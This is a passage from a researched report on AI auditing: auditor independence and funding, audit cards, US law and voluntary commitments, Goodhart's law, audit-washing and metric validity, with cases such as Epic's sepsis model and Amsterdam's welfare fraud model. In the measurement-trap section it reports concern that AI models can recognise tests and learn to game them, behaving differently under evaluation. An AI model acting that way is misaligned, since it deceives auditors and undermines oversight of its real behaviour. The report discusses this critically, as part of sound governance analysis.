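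A company can also change a system after the audit without changing the model, for example by loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or rewriting the model's standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when these change materially. Software would monitor everyday changes, while auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident.

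Nobody has agreed how big a change to an AI system must be to invalidate its audit. If every small update did, companies would rarely have a valid audit, but if only a new model did, an old certificate could cover a product that had changed greatly since it was audited.

### Who pays, who chooses and who checks the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors, as warnings of what can happen when audit firms depend on a few large clients. They say an auditor's payment should never depend on the audit's result, but that this is not enough if the auditor fears losing the next contract.

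In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An auditor that earned equal fees from six developers would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

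Insurers could pay instead, since they have a financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. A regulator could pay from a common fund, or the industry could contribute through a levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these alternatives because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they say that at level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company should pay.

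Developers also currently decide whether to admit outside testers and negotiate most of the terms in private, so a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not be invited back. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but want those agreements made public so that readers know what an auditor could not reveal.

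It will be hard to find enough independent experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members with shares take part if they disclose them.

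Someone also has to check the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards subject to government approval, sometimes have a second auditor repeat an audit, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. A significant share of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing, to stop the industry from capturing it.

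Manheim and colleagues emphasize writing standards more than policing auditors. They want a permanent board because fixed standards go out of date. ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it changed completely in less than a year, so a standard written for the original release would soon have been useless. The board would include developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public, and would keep revising its guidance, as accounting boards do when new questions arise. The paper leaves open how to fund the board and whether it should accredit auditors.

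The two proposals differ over what to do when an auditor finds a fault. Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and company to work together, and allow the company to fix problems before the results come out. Manheim and colleagues say that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its full purpose, and that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company has since corrected it. Otherwise the company can use the audit to debug its system for free, and readers never learn that it had been ready to release something unsafe. The approaches are compatible only if the published report includes the faults the company fixed.

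Some standards for auditors already exist. In July 2025, BSI, Britain's national standards body, published a standard for firms that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI (BSI, 2025). It is intended to protect businesses against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. *UK moves to regulate AI audit 'wild west' with first global standard* (Accountancy Age, 2025) describes it as the first global standard of its kind. Certification covers how a company manages AI and does not directly measure a particular model's error rate.

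Davis and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the system-level audits in their review were still concepts or proposals. They concluded that such work looked more like evaluation than formal auditing.

### Audit cards

Readers can judge an audit only if they know how the auditor did it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information, which could stand alone or be part of an existing report. The form would state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

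Staufer and colleagues compared this list with 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Only 7 specified the auditors' access or resources. Just 3 covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation selected its auditors, and even those tended to describe the people hired to serve as a human comparison group. None identified what kind of change would make the findings obsolete.

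These figures measure what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score may still describe excellent work. Of 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only 2 required or recommended disclosing the auditors' access and resources. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest company could fill in an audit card falsely, but the card would at least make omissions easy to see.

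### What US law requires and what companies have promised

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it requires annual independent audits only from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

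This gives Illinois the forum and the consequence that Bovens's definition requires, although the consequence is small. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue for any company that must be audited, and no more than the estimated price of a level 2 audit.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also binding laws, but neither requires an audit. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both make large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

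The Illinois audit checks compliance, so its value depends on what the company has to comply with. Brundage and colleagues, writing before Illinois acted, observed that existing rules mostly require developers to have safety policies and set few requirements for their content. The Illinois act follows the same basic template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors there may therefore spend much of their time checking whether a company follows policies it wrote itself.

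The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

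A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty under the accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). When the companies signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House had considered making the commitments binding.

Under both the Illinois act and the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards a different way of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the six companies' deadline for hiring theirs.

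## The case that audits built on metrics give false assurance

Advocates of inside access assume that an auditor who sees more will get closer to the truth. Some critics think the trouble starts before the auditor sees anything, when an organisation learns that it will be audited and what the auditor will measure. The public may then be worse off than with no audit, because people stop worrying once they hear that an expert has checked.

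### Checking what can be checked

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the classic version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published in 1997). He traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that auditors could not deliver everything those demands implied. An auditor cannot sit in on every lesson in a school or every operation in a hospital, but can much more easily check that the organisation has a system for controlling quality and that the paperwork shows staff following it. Managers therefore formalise more of the work so that there is paperwork to check. Staff spend time producing it, and undocumented work gets less attention.

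AI companies could go the same way, now that they can get certificates for their management procedures alone.

Writing in The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that business and government tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks. But he complained that Britain had stretched "a narrow conception of audit" too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

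The argument is more a warning than an established finding. In *The audit society - second thoughts* (2000), Power conceded that many of his book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the "audit explosion" extended beyond Britain. A later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to explain why auditing keeps spreading despite the criticism. It suggests that keeping an audit trail gives auditors evidence and also shapes how the people who keep it are inclined to act.

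### Goodhart's law in a crash test

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, described a problem now known as Goodhart's law. Once people know which measure they are judged by, they work on improving the measure instead of the thing it stands for, and it becomes a worse guide to that thing. This can happen without cheating, as an American crash test shows.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, introduced a test that resembles clipping a tree: a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side, because there isn't always a front passenger. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a "good" rating. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards,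 Just Auto reported.

Before the test existed, manufacturers had no rating to gain by making one front corner stronger than the other, so a crash on the driver's side would have been a reasonable guide to both. Once the test was in place, strengthening the driver's side earned a better rating, but strengthening the passenger's side cost money without improving the rating. When IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side, only one did equally well. The ratings were still accurate for drivers, but buyers could no longer assume that they applied to front-seat passengers. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap*.

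*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research by Wu (2025) finding that when a regulator expresses a rule as a narrow metric, such as crash-test dummy readings, the organisations that aim at the test and neglect the rule's broader purpose are mainly those without strong internal alignment.

The experience of English ambulance services suggests that performance records from real use are no safer from this problem than staged crash tests. Each country in the UK set a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Only England included the target in published star ratings, and a chief executive whose service got no stars could lose their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England met the target, but also discusses evidence of gaming there. Public Finance's *Flawed targets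 and the ambulance service* describes services sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure that one arrived in time. They stood down one in four of the vehicles before it got there. Patients with less urgent needs, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited several hours.

Holding people to account with metrics requires consequences, but those consequences also make gaming worthwhile. Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences, and Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance data have little effect unless they threaten the reputations of poor performers. They cite a controlled experiment in Wisconsin in which hospitals named in a public ranking made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals whose managers got the report privately. Patients did not move to the better hospitals, so managers were protecting their reputations rather than their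 market share. After New York began publishing death rates for heart surgery, it reached the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any US state by 1992, but publication also gave surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients.

### The measurement trap

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco apply Goodhart's law to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They argue that AI oversight relies on instruments that are part of the system they are supposed to measure. Developers compete on public benchmarks and organise their work around them, so each test influences the next generation of models. Some test questions have also ended up in the training data. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened by accident with several benchmarks for GPT-4. A higher score may then mean that a model is more capable, or only that it was trained on the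 questions.

Gasser and colleagues give Volkswagen as the most extreme example of the problem. Its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do this deliberately, but Gasser and colleagues are more worried that a model could learn to do it without being told to, and some models can already recognise tests. They write that with AI "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it", whereas in schools and car factories people have to study the test and decide how to respond.

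That overstates what happens in an ordinary audit. Testing a finished model does not normally change it. The test shapes the model only if the developer trains on it, or on something like it, or chooses between versions by their scores. An auditor can therefore slow this process by keeping the questions private and changing them often, though developers will still learn what kind of thing the auditor looks for.

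Gasser and colleagues accept that better tests help, but they expect every test to wear out. They want institutions that notice when this is happening. A standing body would check whether each metric still tracks the risk or behaviour that its designers had in mind. It would watch for several warning signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale
- leading systems that become hard to tell apart
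- benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use
- test material in the training data

Every major evaluation scheme would also lapse unless someone showed that it still worked. Several evaluators with different incentives would measure different things, and nobody would merge the results into a single score. For a hiring tool, one metric might measure how well it identifies suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it still performs well on new kinds of applicant. If a company improved one number by making another worse, the decline would be visible.

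They compare this to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by about two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror, but with a badly calibrated instrument and no effective independent cross-check. More tests with the same instrument would have produced the same wrong answer.

The hardest part of the proposal is knowing when a metric has stopped working, because that requires other evidence of what is happening in the world. Gasser and colleagues point out that such evidence is scarce, since organisations put far more effort into testing AI before release than into monitoring it afterwards. A regulator that replaces its metric every two years will also find it harder to show that a company's error rate has risen over five years. Running the old and new metrics side by side for a time would help, but it would cost more.

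### Audit-washing and who does the work

Companies can also benefit from an audit that was weak from the start. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) examines the hope that mandatory audits will make companies and public agencies answer for the harm their algorithms cause. *Audit-washing* means using a weak audit to make a poor or unlawful practice look approved. This can happen even if everything the auditor writes is true. Suppose Michigan had hired a firm to check whether its fraud detector flagged cases faster than human staff. The detector might have passed, and the agency could have told claimants that independent experts had audited it.

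Vague standards make this easier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which could cover almost anything. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, warned that whoever conducts the audit can therefore narrow it to the issues that threaten the company least. The accounting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods, because the law did not specify any.

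AI Now's larger objection, which would apply even to careful audits, is that policies built on audits and access to data tend to leave the work of finding harm to academics, charities and the communities that the system has hurt. These groups have little money and often depend on the company's cooperation. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the policing of multibillion-dollar companies by under-resourced outsiders "a fairly weak foundation".

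The companies also gain influence over what counts as an audit. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published their own auditing tools. AI Now argues that firms can treat procedural requirements as a routine business expense, and that legislators occupied with audits may never write stricter rules. It cites a US Chamber of Commerce representative who told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

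That testimony shows what business preferred, but not that Congress would have passed stricter rules if nobody had proposed audits. The EU's AI Act bans some practices and imposes testing and monitoring duties on others, so one law can combine both approaches.

### What the critics want instead

AI Now wants more "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice instead of requiring a company to study it. A ban can address whether a practice is just, which a performance metric cannot measure. AI Now quotes two other critics, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" For example, a face-recognition system with no errors might still be an unacceptable way to watch a protest.

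Where a practice stays legal, AI Now prefers investigations by regulators to general-purpose audits. Australia's competition regulator took the travel site Trivago to court over its algorithms, and Britain's privacy regulator investigated the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Both regulators were investigating whether a company had broken a clearly stated rule, and they could weigh technical evidence with other evidence, such as testimony from executives. Regulators still inspect algorithms in these investigations, so AI Now's disagreement with audit supporters is partly about who should do the inspecting and what standard they should apply.

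Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it passed an audit, so the company has a reason to look for faults that no auditor measures. However, claimants need proof, which often means the logs and metrics that an audit would have required. Claims can also be slow, and those in Michigan took nearly nine years.

A right to contest a decision works faster than an audit and lets people raise facts that no metric includes, but it depends on people using it. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people did not appeal mistaken fraud penalties, which stood until the agency reviewed the cases in bulk.

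Some critics want affected people to have a say before a system harms anyone. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) describes what is needed to build "a true democratic system of algorithmic accountability". Gasser and colleagues propose that engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. AI Now fears that companies will treat such consultation as another formality, demanding unpaid work from the people they have harmed without giving them any power to refuse the system.

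The critics therefore disagree with each other about procedure. Gasser and colleagues distrust fixed targets and would rather specify how people make decisions, while AI Now distrusts procedure and wants fixed prohibitions. A legislator could adopt both approaches by banning the worst practices and regularly reviewing the rest, but would still have to decide which practices to ban.

### How far better audits answer the critics

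Audit supporters accept many of these criticisms. Brundage and colleagues include Goodhart's law in their glossary, and their graded assurance levels are meant to stop a brief check from passing as a thorough one. Manheim and colleagues warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that audits led by industry lack credibility. They conclude that audits need better standards. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require AI audits and oversee the professionals who conduct them, as happens in finance. Those audits would cover the data and how a company deploys a system, as well as the model.

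The later history of the crash test supports them. The flawed test had made drivers safer, and IIHS extended that protection to passengers by adding a passenger-side version after it noticed the weakness. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result on that side to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that virtually every vehicle the institute tests now earns a good rating on both sides.

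This reply works well against most audit-washing, because a law can set the scope of an audit, give the auditor access to the logs and stop the company from choosing its own examiner. It also works against Goodhart's law when the tester knows what the metric is for and can revise it in time. IIHS had both advantages. Everyone agreed that passengers should survive crashes, and car designs change slowly enough that a correction after several years was still useful, whereas an AI product can change within weeks.

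Better auditing helps less when people disagree about what counts as harm. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. A more precise standard would make the auditor's job easier, but it would also give the company a clearer target and cover less of the harm. Even a good audit cannot settle whether a welfare agency should use software to accuse people of fraud. Voters and legislators have to decide that, though they would decide better if they knew how often the accusations were wrong.

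### Five questions of fact

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much error a public agency may impose on innocent people. The rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do the metrics measure what matters? Publishing an error rate does little good if the rate misses the harm that people care about.
2. Do legal mandates yield useful audits? Supporters expect a well-written law to prevent audit-washing, while critics expect companies to find the narrowest reading of it.
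3. Can outsiders trust the records? If a company can alter its logs or a model can behave differently under test, published results may mislead, and even an auditor with inside access may miss the problem.
4. Do people use the numbers well? Overseers might catch more errors when they have performance data, or they might trust the system more than they should.
5. Can regulators act on the results? Without a body that has the power and the expertise to respond, even an accurate record may have no consequences.

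## Whether the numbers measure what a standard protects

An auditor can confirm that a company counted its errors correctly without learning whether it counted the right thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a benefits agency wants software that detects fraud, but its files show only which claimants its investigators penalised. Software that matched those files perfectly would score 100% even though it repeated every mistake the investigators had made.

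At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University put construct validity first among the qualities of a good evaluation. He noted that people who test chatbots have little data on real conversations with them. Hanna Wallach added that evaluators usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. More data cannot fix this because it only narrows the confidence interval around an estimate of the wrong quantity.

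### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software more than half of US hospitals use, built a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Epic developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

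The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

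*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. Its precision was about 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. It identified only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the people an alert could have helped most.

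Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. A hospital buys an alert to tell its doctors something they don't yet know, and Epic's figure did not measure whether the alert did so.

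*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives a second example, a sepsis model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. The rate fell because the model had learned to recognise signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

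The model's performance also depended on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital with very sick patients therefore could not rely on a performance figure from a healthier population.

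Epic released a second version in 2022, which it can tune to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems while the first version ran silently in the background. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what outsiders measured.

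| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital still could not copy another's settings. The threshold that caught 60% of cases at Emory was more than twice Michigan's.

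The last row changes the meaning of "60% of cases". On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who became septic in their first hour, when the model is unreliable if no blood count is available. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of all cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of everyone with sepsis.

Precision also depends on what the researcher counts. Michigan's 13% comes from counting each hospital stay once. If the researcher instead counts every score above the threshold separately, and treats it as correct only if sepsis begins within four hours, precision falls to 2%. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who gets repeated alerts.

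The new study still has part of the old problem, because it identified sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as a case. A better model also helps only the hospitals that install it, and in August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

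### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The city had reason to be careful, because false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

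Leaving out nationality did not make the model treat nationalities alike, and, as with COMPAS, whether it was fair depended on the metric. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
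| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second metric and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third, which Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, since an investigation can involve demands for bank statements or a home visit.

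That choice meant the city could have met its fairness standard while treating innocent people differently by nationality. The table implies that 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones were worth investigating by the city's own labels, which leaves 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others innocent. Only innocent people can be wrongly flagged, so if the city had met its standard exactly by wrongly flagging 14% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of a needless investigation and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance. The city also could not simply trust the labels, which it admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

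In a trial on past applications, with no consequences for applicants, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city retrained it, giving less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants among those whose applications had deserved investigation. The gap nearly disappeared. But parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared relatively worse after the retraining, and the city had not checked for that.

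In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which was roughly the reverse of the original bias. The journalists also found that it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. One likely reason is that more than half of the training examples were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

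The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so a pilot of that size could neither establish nor rule out such a bias.

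The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

This is a good example of a metric leading to a decision, since officials measured a live system and acted on the result. The public record is less satisfactory. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff. The entry gives these test results without the results of the pilot.

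### Error rates that platforms define for themselves

Amsterdam at least disclosed how it calculated its metric. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on how they moderate content. The reports must include the accuracy and error rate of the platforms' automated systems, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. A reader might expect to compare Facebook's error rate with TikTok's.

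The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, but later rules set the format of the reports without defining the metrics. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design platform Canva, considers the resulting information essentially meaningless.

Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, and 50,000 of them broke no rule. Of the people affected, 20,000 appeal and 10,000 win. The company could report an error rate of about 5% by re-examining a random sample of removals, 1% by dividing successful appeals by removals, or 50% by dividing successful appeals by all appeals. Each figure is correct, but a table that set one company's 1% beside another's 5% would not show which had the higher error rate, because the two were calculated differently.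 The company could also reduce the 1% by making appeals harder to file. None of the three figures measures how much illegal material the software missed.

The same problem arises with real data. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta acted against 66.6 million items of adult nudity and sexual activity, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but cannot calculate what share of removals were wrong, because many people never appeal and Meta does not publish its own estimate. In 2019, experts whom Meta had commissioned warned against using appeal results as the only public measure of accuracy and asked the company to publish precision and recall, which it has not done.

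Companies can produce such figures because they see everything on their platforms and can have people judge a random sample of it. Davy reports that they do this for internal decisions. Leaked documents showed Meta had estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta responded that the documents gave a selective view.

The companies also influenced what the law requires. When the Commission consulted on the act in 2020, it asked platforms which metrics they already published. The final list of metrics closely resembles the options in that question, so the law largely made existing voluntary reports compulsory.

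The reports have become more uniform. HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025), from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined seven platforms' reports for 2024 and found that each used its own categories. Facebook put about 45% of users' notices of illegal content under "other". The European Commission has since imposed a common template, and companies published the first reports using it in early 2026. The template covers accuracy indicators for automated tools, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the volume of moderation decisions as an example of what people can now easily compare. Readers can see which platform removes more scams, but they still can't tell which platform's decisions are more often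 right.

The act's required audits might help, and Zornetta (2026) sees them as one of the act's most significant answers to disclosures that nobody could verify. But confirming that a company calculated its own metric correctly does not make that metric comparable with other companies' metrics. A regulator would have to prescribe one sampling method and one formula to make them comparable. Davy suggests that regulators could also expect the largest platforms to include precision and recall in the risk assessments they must publish, as evidence that moderation works.

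### Faults in the audit itself

Auditors sometimes test a benchmark's validity by editing its questions. A model's score should stay about the same when only the wording or layout changes, but it should change when the meaning is edited so that the right answer is different. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran this test on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded the faults in their own software. They group these faults into five kinds, none of which a reader could have detected from the reported numbers.

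- *The edit never reached the model.* On two benchmarks, the scoring program ignored a change to the labels on the answer options every time. The model would have looked perfectly stable because it was seeing the same question twice.
- *The program could not read the answers.* It extracted only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness and marked the rest wrong. An edit that changed how the model phrased its answers could then change its score.
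- *The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules.* One model scored 99% on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, so the model was choosing the stereotype almost every time.
- *The uncertainty calculation was wrong.* It sampled original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belonged with its original, and this distorted the confidence intervals.
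- *The metric did not suit the test.* The audit rewarded models whose answers changed with the meaning. But one benchmark swaps the social group in a question to see whether the answer stays the same, as a fair model's should. A score that never moved could mean a fair model or a useless test.

Li and colleagues introduced one scoring error while fixing another, and noticed the new one only because they inspected the raw output. The corrected program searched for two possible answers among a model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the most common category.

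The self-audit covered ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks and two counted as exploratory. None could count as confirmed, because two of the six required checks were not yet fully in place. The lack of confirmed results is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are invalid. One team's experience with its own code also does not show how common such faults are elsewhere.

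A regulator should ask for more than the final score. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of the faults they found, including the wrong number each fault produced and how much the repair changed that number. An auditor who does this voluntarily may look less competent than one who reports no faults, so the request would work better as a rule for all auditors. A regulator could also plant a known fault in a test system and see whether the audit catches it.

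### When every part passes

Audits of AI systems often test only the model, as the melanoma audit did. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The main causes they list include control software that Boeing had changed without adequate review and pilots who had not been trained to counter its errors. A test of the software alone would not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

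The sepsis alert has the same weakness. In 2023 staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If a model caught 60% of cases and staff acknowledged true and false alerts at the same 13% rate, they would acknowledge an alert for only about 8% of septic patients. The AUC would be the same whether staff read every alert or none. The article contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. A trial of TREWS at several sites measured deaths, which fell.

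Studies of whole systems in public agencies are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an independent audit that follows five years of real decisions at a public employment agency through each stage of recruitment. An agency may have a fair ranking model and still treat groups unequally if staff filter candidates before or after the model ranks them.

### What a valid metric needs

A regulator can rely on an error rate only if its publisher states six things. A welfare agency could state them for a fraud detector as follows.

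| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To limit how many honest claimants the agency accuses |
| Population | Everyone who claimed between January and June, under version 4 of the tool |
| Denominator | All honest claimants, including those the tool never flagged |
| Ground truth | The verdict of a trained reviewer who sees the full file but not the tool's score |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval, and how the agency drew the sample |
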